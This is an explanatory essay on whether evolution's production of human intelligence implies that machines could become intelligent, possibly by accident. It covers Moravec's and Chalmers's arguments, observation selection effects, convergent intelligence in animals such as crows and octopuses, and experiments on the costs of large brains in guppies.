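# Evolution as a precedent for minds: how rare intelligence is, and whether machines could acquire it by accident

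## The argument from evolution to machine minds

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits that help organisms survive and reproduce become more common over generations. It works without foresight or understanding, yet over nearly four billion years it produced human beings, who can do mathematics and build cities. Since the 1970s, a number of computer scientists and philosophers have argued that if such a process produced human intelligence, then engineers, who understand something of what they are doing, should be able to produce intelligence in machines, and perhaps even a blind search on a fast enough computer would. This is usually called the evolutionary argument for artificial intelligence (AI).

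The argument concerns *general intelligence*, the ability to learn and solve problems across very many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. A system has human-level general intelligence if it at least matches people across nearly all of those tasks. In this argument, a *mind* is any system with general intelligence.

### Flight and thought

Hans Moravec, a computer scientist then at Stanford University, made an early version of the argument in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), which compared thinking with flying. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people achieved it, and once people had engines with enough power for their weight, they outdid the animals within decades. Moravec thought machine intelligence was at the stage flight had been before the aeroplane. Animals had shown that intelligence was possible,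 and machines mainly lacked processing power, which he estimated was too low by a factor of up to a million.

Moravec argued that if something evolved, designing an equally good one cannot be impossibly difficult, because evolution and engineering face the same problem. The number of possible assemblies grows exponentially with the number of parts, so neither can try them all, and both build in stages instead. For a device that depends on a hundred yes-or-no choices, testing every combination would take about 10^30 trials. If the choices fall into ten groups of ten, and each group can be tested separately, about 10,000 trials are enough. But if half-finished versions are useless, working in stages saves nothing, and any working design would have been found by luck.

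The unsigned *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) accept that more processing power might well be part of the shortest path to human-level intelligence, but object that the ideas then current in AI might not yield it even with a billion times the power. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, a sceptic about flying machines points out that evolution needed billions of generations of billions of individuals to produce birds, and suspects that inventors would have to breed their machines in the same slow way. They did not have to, so in this respect the comparison with flight counts in Moravec's favour. How far their machines surpass birds depends on the measure. AI Impacts (2020), in a case study of two animals and ten machines, lists hovering, turning and taking off among the many aspects of flight that could be scored separately.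 The comparison is further complicated because flight evolved several times, whereas human-level intelligence, as far as anyone knows, evolved once.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) later reduced the argument to two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution could do that, then we can produce AI before long. He concluded that, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long. "Before long" may mean centuries, and defeaters include disasters, a lack of interest or a deliberate effort to stop the work. The second premise rests on Moravec's idea that evolution worked without intelligence, so people who apply theirs should produce human-level intelligence much faster.

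One of several objections to this argument that Chalmers lists is that evolution may have needed an enormous amount of luck. He responds by adding "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. This makes the second premise safer, but it turns the first from a plain fact of biology into a claim about odds. As Chalmers acknowledges, anyone who suspects extraordinary luck will now reject the first premise instead.

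Chalmers also keeps consciousness out of the argument. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block had contended that a system could reproduce human behaviour and still lack understanding or experience. Chalmers disagrees with them about systems that copy the brain's internal organisation as well as its outputs, but he does not need to settle that dispute here, so he stipulates that only behaviour and dispositions to behave count towards intelligence. This suits the evidence, because animal experiments and tests of computer programs show what a creature or program can do, but not whether it feels anything. If the evolutionary argument succeeds, it shows that machines could be intelligent in this sense, but not whether they would have experiences.

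### Two versions and a shared premise

The short version leaves unsaid how the engineers are supposed to succeed. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separate two arguments that it runs together. What they call the *argument from problem difficulty* treats evolution as a clue to how hard the problem is, whatever method people end up using. In paraphrase:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
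2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is not hard for evolutionary processes.
3. If it is not hard for evolution, then building human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

The conclusion is that engineers will build a machine mind before long. Shulman and Bostrom consider the first premise well established and are willing to grant the last.

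The third is less secure. It relies on optimism about human problem-solving, and the history of life gives no grounds for that optimism. Too much optimism would also make the argument unnecessary, since someone confident that engineers will solve even extremely difficult problems doesn't need evidence from evolution. Carl Shulman's slides for a talk, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, offer some support by treating evolution's achievement as an upper bound on difficulty. Evolution has vast populations and long ages, and explores small random changes near what already works. People have less time and fewer resources, but they have theory and can plan. Fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission are all hard for evolution to reach and comparatively easy for a technological civilisation. But Shulman notes that the size of this advantage varies from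 problem to problem. In the 1970s Moravec found that machines did worst at what people do most naturally, such as seeing, hearing and common-sense reasoning. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years, so the upper bound it sets could still be very high.

The *argument from evolutionary algorithms* relies less on ingenuity. An evolutionary algorithm is a program that imitates variation and selection: it makes many candidate solutions, keeps the better ones, alters them and repeats. This argument shares the first two premises above and adds that computers will soon be fast enough to match, within a human timescale, all the relevant searching that natural selection did. Running such programs should then produce what evolution produced, including human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that a straightforward re-run would need far more computing power than the computers of 2012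 could provide, so the argument depends on how much of the process a programmer could leave out.

Both arguments need the second premise, that intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce. This seems safe to assume because evolution did produce it.

### What our own origin cannot tell us

To show what could be wrong with that thought, Shulman and Bostrom describe two ways the world might be. In *Non-hard Intelligence*, many simple designs for intelligence exist, and a smooth path of small improvements leads from the most primitive nervous systems to brains like ours. Most planets with life go on to produce human-level intelligence. In *Hard Intelligence*, workable designs are rare and no smooth path leads to them. Evolution needs extraordinary luck, and only one living planet in 10^1000 has it. (The observable universe contains something like 10^80 atoms, so this scenario gives much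 chance of any intelligence at all only if the universe is vastly larger than the part we can see.)

Under both Non-hard Intelligence and Hard Intelligence, inhabitants who look into their past find that evolution produced them. There are far fewer of them under Hard Intelligence, but they find the same thing because the planets where evolution failed have nobody on them to report the failure. Similarly, a survey of lottery winners would find that every respondent bought a winning ticket, whatever the odds were. This is an *observation selection effect*, a bias that arises because observers can see only the kinds of history that produce observers.

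Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, makes the point exact. The odds between two hypotheses after some evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities of the evidence under each hypothesis. An evolved civilisation is certain to find that it evolved, whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve, so the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. Now suppose that echolocation, the sonar of bats and dolphins, arises on every planet comparable to ours under one hypothesis and on only 1% of them under another. A civilisation could exist on a planet without sonar, so finding it on Earth favours the first hypothesis by a factor of 100. An engineer who reasons that neither sonar nor intelligence can be terribly hard, because both evolved, is therefore justified only about sonar.

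This calculation assumes that we should reason as if we were a typical evolved civilisation, which philosophers dispute. Under a rival rule, the Self-Indication Assumption, our existence is itself strong evidence that intelligence evolves easily. If the calculation holds, it applies to earlier steps in our evolution as well as the last step to humanity. The origin of life, the first complex cells and the first nervous systems are all part of our ancestry, so we would find them in our past however improbable they were. Traits outside our line of descent and the dates of events are not guaranteed by our existence in this way, so they can still provide some evidence.

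The selection effect also leaves intact the modest claim that evolution can produce intelligence. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, calls Darwinian evolution an existence proof for algorithms that generate general intelligence, and argues that letting an algorithm learn as much as possible for itself is the only approach we know can work, since it has already worked once. A single success does prove possibility, even if evolution failed on 10^1000 other planets. But it does not show how often the same procedure would succeed if repeated, which researchers need to know. Clune says that evolution had to meet "the correct conditions" and used unfathomable amounts of computation.

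### Three kinds of search

Running the procedure again means running a *search*, in the broad sense of any process that tries variants and keeps those that score better. Natural selection fits this definition, though the word "score" is a strain because nobody assigns scores. Organisms vary, offspring inherit some of the variation, more are born than can survive, and the variants that leave more descendants spread. *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (2021) points out that evolution happens to any organisms that reproduce under pressure to survive, although it may look like an algorithm acting on them from outside.

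In an evolutionary algorithm, a programmer decides how to encode a candidate, how to alter it at random and, usually, which formula (the *fitness function*) determines which candidates get copied.

*Gradient descent*, the method behind today's neural networks, goes about it differently again. A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. Engineers choose a *loss function*, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are on some examples. Calculus then gives the direction in which a small change to all the weights at once would reduce the loss fastest, and the program takes a small step that way:

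new weights = old weights − η × (gradient of the loss)

Here η is the size of the step. In the common version, *stochastic* gradient descent, the program estimates the gradient from a few randomly chosen examples at each step, and it often repeats the step millions of times. Gradient descent calculates which nearby variant would be better, whereas evolution tries out a population of competing variants.

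| | Natural selection | Evolutionary algorithm | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where variants come from | Mutation and the reshuffling of genes | Random changes to an encoding that a programmer chose | A calculated change to the weights of a network that engineers laid out |
| What decides which are kept | Survival and reproduction | Usually a fitness function that a programmer wrote | A loss function that engineers chose |
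| What the environment is | The physical world and the other organisms in it | A simulation or a set of test problems | Training data or practice tasks, which people mostly select |

Selection and gradient descent are mathematically more alike than they appear in the table. In population genetics, Lande's equation gives the change in a population's average traits as a matrix *G* multiplied by the gradient of the logarithm of average fitness. *G* records how much heritable variation each trait has and which traits vary together. So selection, like gradient descent, follows a gradient, in this case toward higher fitness, with *G* changing the direction and size of the step. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) discusses this likeness and cites a stronger result by Kucharavy and colleagues, who turned a model of mutation from population genetics into a class of evolutionary algorithms and showed that,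 in a limiting case, these become equivalent to stochastic gradient descent.

This weakens the objection that evolution has too little in common with neural network training to serve as a precedent, but it does little to show that the two processes would produce the same result. The equations describe how to climb a given slope. The slope itself depends on the score and the environment, the two rows of the table in which nature and the laboratory differ most. *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) stresses that evolution produced the human brain with no designer, loss function or training pipeline, and concludes that intelligence can come from a process without any stand-in objective. But the absence of these things can also count against the argument, because selection favoured cleverness only where it led to more descendants, whereas an engineer can reward cleverness directly.

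"Unguided" is therefore a matter of degree. In an *unguided search*, nobody specifies the design to be found, but people may still choose many other things. Natural selection had no such help. When gradient descent trains a network whose layout engineers picked, on data that people wrote, the search is unguided only in that nobody sets the weights by hand. Clune's proposal would leave more to the algorithm, which would work out the network's layout, the learning rule and the series of environments to learn in.

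### By accident, and how rare

People often say that human intelligence arose by accident. This can mean that nobody intended it, which on the ordinary scientific account is true of everything that evolved. An unintended result can still be likely, as when rain reaches the sea. "By accident" can also mean that the result was improbable, which is true under Hard Intelligence and false under Non-hard Intelligence.

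Machine intelligence could be an accident in the sense that nobody intended it, yet not in the sense that it took luck. Suppose a company that wants only a text predictor trains a network to predict text and finds that it has general intelligence. The company did not intend this, but it might not have been luck, if almost any large network with that training would have turned out the same. A laboratory could also aim at general intelligence, with no idea what design would provide it, and succeed through a fluke it could never repeat. The evolutionary argument requires that the result not depend on luck, and intentions matter to it only so far as they change the odds.

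Two questions need evidence. The first is how rare intelligence is in nature, meaning on how many planets with life, and along how many branches of life on Earth, anything like it appears. The second is whether any such rarity carries over to machines. It might not if the improbable step was the chemistry of the first cells, because programmers start with working computers and never have to repeat that step. But if the improbable step was finding a brain design that could keep improving, programmers may face the same difficulty in software.

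## How often intelligence evolved on Earth

Earth is the only planet where anyone can check how often evolution produces intelligence. Biologists and astronomers have argued about Earth's record for decades, often when discussing the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), in which astronomers look for radio signals from other civilisations. That search is more worthwhile if living things readily become intelligent.

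### One species in 50 billion

George Gaylord Simpson, a leading evolutionary biologist of the twentieth century, argued in *The Nonprevalence of Humanoids* (1964) against expecting creatures like us on other planets. According to the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris in *The non-prevalence of humanoids?* (2003), Simpson accepted that so large a universe must hold many inhabited planets, however rare life is. But he denied that Earth's history is any guide to what happens on them. Each species results from a long chain of particular events, and no extinct species has ever evolved again, even on the planet where it first evolved.

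Stephen Jay Gould, another palaeontologist, turned this into a thought experiment in his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, imagining that we could rewind the tape of life and play it again. Skeptic's *The Asteroid That Made a Mouse Into a Man* quotes him as doubting that "anything like Homo sapiens" would evolve again in a million replays. Gould called such outcomes contingent. In *Simon Conway Morris's new book once again claims that the evolution of human-like creatures was inevitable* (2015), a post on the website Why Evolution Is True, the biologist Jerry Coyne points out that a contingent event can still have a cause. The asteroid impact that ended the dinosaurs' dominance probably followed from the laws of physics, and "contingent" means only that we know too little to predict such events. This doesn't refute Gould's claim, since another planet would have different asteroids.

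The debate that shaped later discussion appeared in a newsletter on the search for extraterrestrial life and then in *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan* (1996). Mayr, a Harvard biologist, went through the tree of life branch by branch. For about two billion years life consisted only of bacteria and their relatives, in perhaps 50 to 100 lineages, and none of them became intelligent. More complex cells later gave rise to fungi, plants and animals. None of the millions of species of fungi and plants became intelligent either. Animals branched into 60 to 80 major groups, and only one, the chordates (mostly animals with backbones), led to what Mayr called genuine intelligence. Within the chordates he narrowed it down to the mammals, then to the primates, one of roughly 24 mammal orders, and then to one small branch of primates. He estimated that perhaps 50 billion species have existed.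 Only one achieved the kind of intelligence that can found a civilisation, whereas eyes evolved scores of times.

The figure of 50 billion is soft. Mayr called it a matter of speculation, and the astronomer Charles Lineweaver (2007), in *Paleontological Tests*, who shares his conclusion, puts the number of species that have ever lived at about 100 million. But a better count would not settle much, because the odds for a species are not the odds for a planet. Suppose that each of *N* species independently has a probability *p* of reaching human-level intelligence. The chance that at least one of them does so is

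1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* ≈ 1 − e^(−*Np*)

If *p* is one in 50 billion and *N* is 50 billion, the chance of at least one civilisation is about 63%. So on Mayr's own ratio, most planets with a history as rich as Earth's would produce a civilisation.

However, we can't estimate *p* from Earth's record alone. Because of the observation selection effect, the inhabitants of any planet with a civilisation will count at least one success, however small *p* is. The count of one is evidence only against values of *p* much larger than one in 50 billion, since Earth should then have had several such species. Even this inference assumes that the first such species did not get rid of the others.

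Sagan, an astronomer at Cornell University, made a similar objection to Mayr. He argued that if we can extrapolate from Earth, other planets with enormous numbers of species should also produce a technological one before their stars burn out, and if we can't, Mayr's one-in-50-billion argument fails too. The selection effect means we can't extrapolate from Earth, so Mayr's number has no basis, and Sagan's objection doesn't provide another.

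Sagan also thought that Simpson was wrong to focus on humanoids. SETI is looking for what Sagan called the functional equivalent of humans, meaning any creatures that can build and operate radio telescopes, whatever their shape or chemistry. There may be many evolutionary routes to such creatures, and even if each is unlikely, their combined probability may be substantial. By the formula above, a million independent routes, each with a one-in-a-million chance, again give 63%. This is a good answer to Simpson and Gould, whose arguments are about whether something very like our own species would evolve again. But nobody knows how many routes there are, and if there are only ten, the combined probability is still negligible.

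Conway Morris concludes that the evolution of something like humans was inevitable, though the subtitle of his book, *Inevitable Humans in a Lonely Universe*, suggests that he expects few such beings elsewhere. He bases his conclusion on many cases of *convergent evolution*, in which separate lineages independently evolve a similar trait. For example, sabre-toothed predators evolved among both marsupials and placental mammals, and ants, like humans, developed agriculture and warfare. But his cases do not include human-level intelligence itself, so he has to infer its likelihood from the repeated evolution of other traits, including some that intelligence needs.

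### Whether brains tend to grow

Sagan had another argument, which can be tested against the fossil record. He held that, other things being equal, "it is better to be smart than to be stupid", and that fossils show an overall trend towards intelligence. Frank Drake, who conducted the first radio search for other civilisations in 1960, similarly told Lineweaver that brains have steadily grown in all varieties of animals and that mass extinctions, if anything, sped up the process. If they are right, many lineages are evolving towards human-level intelligence, and ours reached it first. Lineweaver calls this the Planet of the Apes Hypothesis, after the 1968 film in which other apes learn to talk and farm after human civilisation falls.

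The trend rests on work by Harry Jerison, who spent decades measuring the skulls of living and fossil animals. Large animals have large brains because of their size, so Jerison corrected for this with the *encephalisation quotient* (EQ), which divides brain weight by body weight raised to a power of about 2/3 or 3/4. On a scale where the average living mammal scores 1, the common ancestor of birds and humans, which lived about 310 million years ago, scored less than 0.1, and humans score about 8. A chart of relative brain size over the past 200 million years therefore rises towards the present.

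Lineweaver's main objection is that Jerison chose to plot the trait in which humans are extreme. Any extreme trait must have evolved from something less extreme, so its history will look like a trend. Lineweaver drew a rough chart of nose length relative to body length, which climbs in the same way until it reaches the elephant, but this doesn't show that animals in general are evolving towards trunks. A fair test must examine lineages after they separated from ours, and most of those on the brain chart stay flat: the reptiles and other lower vertebrates, the archaic mammals, the insectivores, the prosimians, the monkeys and the apes. Humans also get one line on the chart, the same as groups with thousands of species, which makes brain growth look far more common than it is.

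Brain size did increase in three lineages after they split from ours: the birds, the dolphins, and the hoofed mammals together with the carnivores. Lineweaver doubts that these increases were independent. Animals that evolved eyes separately had shared some 3,500 million years of ancestry before spending about 500 million years apart, so they had roughly seven-eighths of their history in common. They inherited the same light-sensitive proteins and the same genetic machinery for building a head. Dolphins and humans likewise inherited a small brain, and a limited set of genetic switches for altering it, from an ancestor that lived about 85 million years ago. Both lineages may have evolved large brains by using the same switches.

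Counting years in this way probably overstates the dependence, because there were no nervous systems for most of the shared 3,500 million years. The relevant measure is how much of a brain the common ancestor already had. Dolphins and humans inherited a brain from theirs, but the ancestors humans share with more distant relatives had little or no brain.

The flat lines are therefore the more solid result. They are strong evidence against Drake's claim that brains grow in all varieties of animals, and they suggest that natural selection has rarely favoured larger brains, perhaps because brains use a lot of energy. They do not show how hard it would be to reach human-level intelligence if something favoured it steadily.

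### Clever animals outside our line

Octopuses are the most distant of our intelligent relatives. Shulman and Bostrom date the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses to at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system, and its other descendants include earthworms and nematodes. Yet octopuses evolved more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles. They remember, communicate by visual signals and use tools. How intelligent they are is debatable, and Mayr included cephalopods, the group that contains octopuses, on his list only as a doubtful case.

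The last common ancestor of humans and crows and ravens lived about 300 million years ago. In a well-known experiment, researchers gave a crow named Betty a straight piece of wire and put a small bucket of food at the bottom of a vertical tube. Betty bent the wire into a hook and pulled up the bucket, although Shulman and Bostrom note that nobody had trained her to do it. Wild crows make tools from sticks and leaves for hunting insects and pass on their ways of using them. They also hide food and deceive other birds to protect it. This wild behaviour shows that Betty was not an anomaly, but it also means she may have been applying an existing skill to a new material instead of working out the problem from nothing.

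Elephants separated from our line much later, about 100 million years ago. They have passed the mirror test, in which an animal must treat its reflection as an image of itself, for instance by using the mirror to examine a mark on its own body. It is unclear how much self-awareness a pass shows, because an animal might learn how a mirror relates to its body without having any richer idea of itself. In a review cited by Shulman and Bostrom, Byrne, Bates and Moss also describe tool use, a sense of number and signs of empathy in elephants, and argue that elephants are comparable to the non-human great apes.

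Fossil evidence of brain size is especially useful for whales and dolphins because it can be dated. According to Lineweaver, dolphins and their close relatives evolved large brains for their body size between about 60 and 20 million years ago. In the roughly 20 million years since, they have not developed technology such as radio telescopes. Lineweaver takes this as strong evidence that a large relative brain size, even if necessary, is not sufficient for human-like intelligence. But dolphins have no hands and cannot light fires under water, so their failure to develop technology could reflect their bodies and surroundings as much as their minds.

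The longer ago an animal's lineage split from ours, the more of its intelligence evolved independently. Octopuses evolved nearly all of theirs independently, but their abilities are the hardest to compare with ours. Elephants and dolphins are easier to compare, but they inherited a mammal's brain from the ancestor they share with us. Birds offer the best compromise, and neuroscientists have also studied them in the most detail.

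*Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* (2025) reports that crow and parrot brains weigh 1 to 25 grams, against about 400 grams for a chimpanzee's, yet describes the birds' cognitive abilities as comparable to those of great apes. The birds also lack the layered cortex that many neuroscientists had thought essential for complex thought. But they share four features with great apes: large numbers of neurons in the areas that combine different kinds of information, a dense supply of dopamine to those areas, a prefrontal cortex or a region with the same function, and similar patterns of activity for holding things in working memory. These features evolved twice, separately in birds and mammals, which suggests that complex cognition may be difficult to achieve without them.

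*Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) compared brain development in chicks, geckos and mice. All three animals have circuits that handle sensory information in equivalent ways in the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, which in mammals includes the cortex. If the animals had inherited these circuits from a common ancestor, the circuits should develop in much the same way. The researchers recorded when and where the neurons of each circuit formed in the embryo, and which genes were active in individual cells. Neurons in matching circuits formed at different times and in different regions of the brain. The circuits therefore most likely evolved separately and came to resemble each other because they do the same job.

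Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) reported these findings under a headline that goes further than the evidence, since the circuits compared handle senses such as sight and hearing, not planning. *Conscious birds* (2025), a review, describes layers and columns in the bird pallium that resemble those of the cortex, but only in its sensory areas. The circuits also didn't evolve entirely independently, as birds and mammals seem to have built them from many of the same parts. Fernando García-Moreno, one of the study's authors, said in a statement from his research institute, Achucarro, that most excitatory neurons, which stimulate the cells they connect to, evolved in new ways in each species. Inhibitory neurons, which quieten other cells, mostly did not. *Comprehensive approach to characterize the circuit between the E and the MVL* (2026) describes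 most of their types as conserved across reptiles, birds and mammals. *Evolutionarily informed gene sets reveal conserved and lineage-modified transcriptional programs* (2026) goes further, describing the underlying cell populations of vertebrate forebrains as deeply conserved and the conflict between models of their evolution as unresolved.

### What convergence can rule out

Starting from a wormlike ancestor, evolution on Earth produced fairly complex cognition several times, including in octopuses and crows. Our own existence did not guarantee this, any more than it guaranteed echolocation, so it is evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom argue that this convergence makes it unlikely that learning, memory and tool use were the great obstacle and that our ancestors got past it by a fluke. The probability that intelligence was hard to evolve is divided among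 the different ways it could have been hard, so ruling one out lowers the total.

Shulman sets out the three remaining possibilities in his slides. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily once there are nervous systems. Or there may be a hard step between the abilities of a chimpanzee, crow or octopus and our own. Or the common ancestor may have had, by extraordinary luck, a type of nervous system that could be extended a long way. Intelligence could then evolve easily in all of its descendants, and convergence among them would not be evidence of how likely that nervous system was to arise.

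Eyes show how such luck might stay hidden. They evolved many times and look very different in humans, octopuses and flies, but they all use proteins called opsins and share some regulatory genes, such as PAX6, that the common ancestor already had. Some obscure feature of the ancestral worm could have been just as important for intelligence and much less likely to evolve. In a later commentary in *Inference*, Lineweaver makes a similar argument about an earlier stage of evolution. Eyes, wings and complex bodies evolved repeatedly among organisms with complex cells, but never in any of the hundreds of other major lineages, so the repeated successes may depend on something that happened once.

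If intelligence evolved on Earth because of luck in the layout of the Solar System or in Earth's geology, it would be rare in the universe but no harder to program. Luck in the evolution of neurons would matter more, because it could mean that what neurons do is hard to reproduce in a machine. Computer models predict the behaviour of single neurons impressively well, but Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that the models might still miss something subtle and important.

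The brains of other clever animals may not be capable of developing any further. Chess programs beat people at chess, but nobody can turn one into a general thinker by adding to it. A crow's or an octopus's brain might likewise use methods that serve the animal well but do not scale. If so, how easily such brains evolved is weak evidence of how easily ours could evolve. Behaviour alone cannot settle this, since two very different designs can solve the same puzzle. Similarities between bird and mammal brains make this limit somewhat less plausible for crows than for octopuses, though nobody has seen a crow's brain scaled up.

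Only one lineage went on from the level of these animals to human-level intelligence, and people disagree about how large that gap is. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, see a continuum, in which crows make tools, wolves and dogs follow another animal's gaze, and many species solve puzzle boxes. They quote a comparative study that found humans have no higher mental abilities "without any precursors" in other animals. Sagan had pointed to Kanzi, a bonobo who discovered how to make stone tools. Mayr granted that ravens, parrots, porpoises and monkeys have some intelligence, but thought the step from there to a civilisation was still very big.

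The existence of precursors shows that our ancestors had something to build on, so human intelligence did not have to evolve in a single leap. But a difference of degree can be as hard to cross as a difference of kind if each further increase has more drawbacks than benefits, or if the separate abilities become powerful only in combination, as some think happened with language. Other animals show that intelligence can evolve to the level of crows and chimpanzees, but the odds of it evolving further could be almost anything.

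### Rivals and predecessors

Even if human-level intelligence is not improbable, the first species to reach it may prevent others from following, which could explain why only humans have it. Mills and colleagues describe this as a general pattern in evolution, in which the first lineage to get somewhere takes up the available resources and competition then stops or eliminates later arrivals. They also use the phrase "pulling up the ladder" for cases where a successful lineage destroys the conditions that allowed it to arise. Sagan saw something similar in human history. Western Europeans destroyed the Aztec civilisation, which had a better astronomical calendar than they did, so nobody will ever know whether the Aztecs would have built radio telescopes in another few centuries.

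Humans may have driven their closest rivals to extinction. Shulman and Bostrom write that advancing human technology has caused mass extinctions, including those of all the other hominins, our closest relatives. Mills and colleagues treat it as an open question whether modern humans drove the Neanderthals to extinction. If they did, Earth may have had at least two species with human-like intelligence until one eliminated the other. Mills and colleagues also consider it possible that such intelligence evolved several times among the hominins, or among primates more widely, and that only the species that prevailed most recently remains.

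The Neanderthals would still not be an independent second case, as octopuses and crows are, because they were our close relatives and both species inherited most of their intelligence from the same ancestors. A Neanderthal civilisation would show that the last steps to civilisation did not depend on some quirk of *Homo sapiens*, which would count against Lineweaver's description of human-like intelligence as specific to one species. It would be very weak evidence of how likely an ape is to become as intelligent as those shared ancestors.

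In an exchange about humanoids in Scientific American, the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins agreed that they are fairly improbable, because if they were more or less inevitable they should have evolved more than once on Earth. But he objected to concluding that they are so improbable that one would not expect two such species in the entire universe. Displacement weakens even his modest inference, because if the first intelligent species usually suppresses the next, most civilisations will find themselves alone on their planet, however easily intelligence evolves. Shulman and Bostrom add that this would not follow if most intelligent species could not manipulate the world well enough to develop technology. But most of the clever animals on Earth can handle tools, with whales and dolphins as the likely exceptions.

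Displacement can also explain why no other intelligent species followed us, but not why none came before. If there is a niche for intelligence that we have only recently filled, Lineweaver asks, who occupied it 500 million years ago, or two billion? An earlier species may have done so. Mills and colleagues note that palaeontologists have given almost no serious attention to whether an earlier industrial civilisation existed within the past 540 million years, and that its traces might have disappeared or be hard to tell from natural ones. This is a reason for some caution about the record, but it is not evidence that such a civilisation existed.

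The lack of earlier civilisations on Earth is weaker evidence than it looks. If the first civilisation on a planet usually prevents a second, then nearly every civilisation is the first on its planet and will find no predecessors. But being first did not guarantee that we would find other animals that had been clever for so long. Dolphins have had large brains for 20 million years. If the last stretch, from large brains to civilisation, were quick and easy, some lineage would probably have crossed it soon after large brains appeared, well before dolphins had had them for that long. Allowing for dolphins' lack of hands, this is some evidence that the last stretch is usually slow, but we can't tell from it whether the stretch typically takes 50 million years or 50 billion.

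## Why evolution seldom favours more intelligence

Relative brain size stayed about the same in most of the lineages that Lineweaver traced. Either mutations that would improve a brain hardly ever occur, or they occur and natural selection removes them because cleverer animals leave fewer descendants. Breeding experiments can help distinguish these two explanations. If the useful variation is missing, selecting for cleverness will not produce cleverer animals. If natural selection has been removing it, the animals should become cleverer within a few dozen generations and probably get worse at something else.

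### What a brain costs

A human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses about 20% of its energy at rest. An animal with a larger brain must find more food or spend less energy elsewhere. In 1995 the anthropologist Leslie Aiello and her colleague Peter Wheeler proposed the *expensive-tissue hypothesis*, which holds that richer food let our ancestors evolve a smaller gut, and that this freed energy for the brain because gut tissue also uses a lot of it. *Divergence in brain size and brain region volumes across wild guppy populations* points out that brain tissue also grows slowly. A larger brain is therefore worth having only where selection for cognitive ability is strong.

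Slow growth is a disadvantage because more animals die before they can breed. Suppose that 80% of a species survive each year. If they start breeding at age two, 64% live long enough to breed, but if a larger brain delays breeding until age six, only 26% do. The survivors would then need to raise about two and a half times as many offspring to make up for the loss. Slow growth also burdens parents. Human children depend on adults for more than a decade, and a mother who is feeding one child has less to give the next. High intelligence should therefore suit the minority of animals that live long, fairly safe lives and have few young.

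*How does variation in the environment and individual cognition explain the existence* lists drawbacks of learning itself, including the time it takes, the risk of relying on bad information and exposure to predators. A short-lived animal has little time to make up for them. For example, an animal might face the same kind of choice *n* times in its life. An inherited rule that is right 80% of the time would get 0.8*n* choices right. A learner that guesses the first ten times, gets half of them right and then makes no more mistakes would get *n* − 5 right, so learning is better only if the choice comes up more than 25 times. An elephant may well face it that often, but an insect that lives for a few weeks may not, and the energy used by the learner's brain raises the threshold further.

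Whether learning helps also depends on how fast the world changes. It helps when conditions differ between generations but hold steady for much of a lifetime. If the best behaviour never changes, selection can improve the inherited rule until there is nothing left to learn, and if it changes from day to day, what the animal learned yesterday is useless. As evidence that learning can help, the same review cites work by Dukas and Bernays in which grasshoppers that were better learners grew faster.

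### Breeding cleverer fish and flies

Comparisons between species can show that large brains go with small guts or late breeding, but not that one causes the other. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy Reveals Costs*, tested the trade-off experimentally in guppies, small fish that bear live young and breed quickly. Weighing a guppy's brain requires killing it, so the researchers let each pair produce at least two clutches before weighing the parents' brains.

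*Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* describes the design, which used three separate stocks of 75 pairs. The researchers calculated how far each fish's brain weight was above or below the weight predicted from its body length, then added the two parents' figures. Offspring of the top quarter of pairs founded a large-brained line, and offspring of the bottom quarter founded a small-brained one. In later generations, the researchers bred from the 30 most extreme pairs in each line.

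The large-brained and small-brained lines diverged rapidly. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports that by the fifth generation they differed by 15.4% in relative brain size and 11.9% in number of neurons. Large-brained females did better than small-brained ones in a test of learning about numbers. But the large-brained lines had smaller guts, especially in males, and produced fewer offspring. In later work on these lines, large-brained females grew more slowly during their first ten weeks, and their smaller guts did not compensate by digesting food more efficiently.

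The researchers bred the lines in opposite directions, for larger and smaller brains, and kept no unselected line for comparison. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap comes from the disadvantage of a larger brain and how much from the advantage of a smaller one. Either way, guppies with smaller brains leave more young, at least in an aquarium with regular food and no predators.

It is less certain whether the large-brained fish were more intelligent. Susan Healy and Candy Rowe disputed that the number test showed better learning, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended their interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. In *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014) found further evidence of better learning in a different test, where large-brained males learned the way through a maze to a female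 faster. But in a reversal test of 96 females, in which the rewarded option keeps switching, brain size did not predict the fish's learning strategies. A larger brain seems to help guppies with some tasks and not others.

Aiello cautioned in National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains* that different species may make different trade-offs for large brains, and said she would like to see the same experiment on mammals such as mice.

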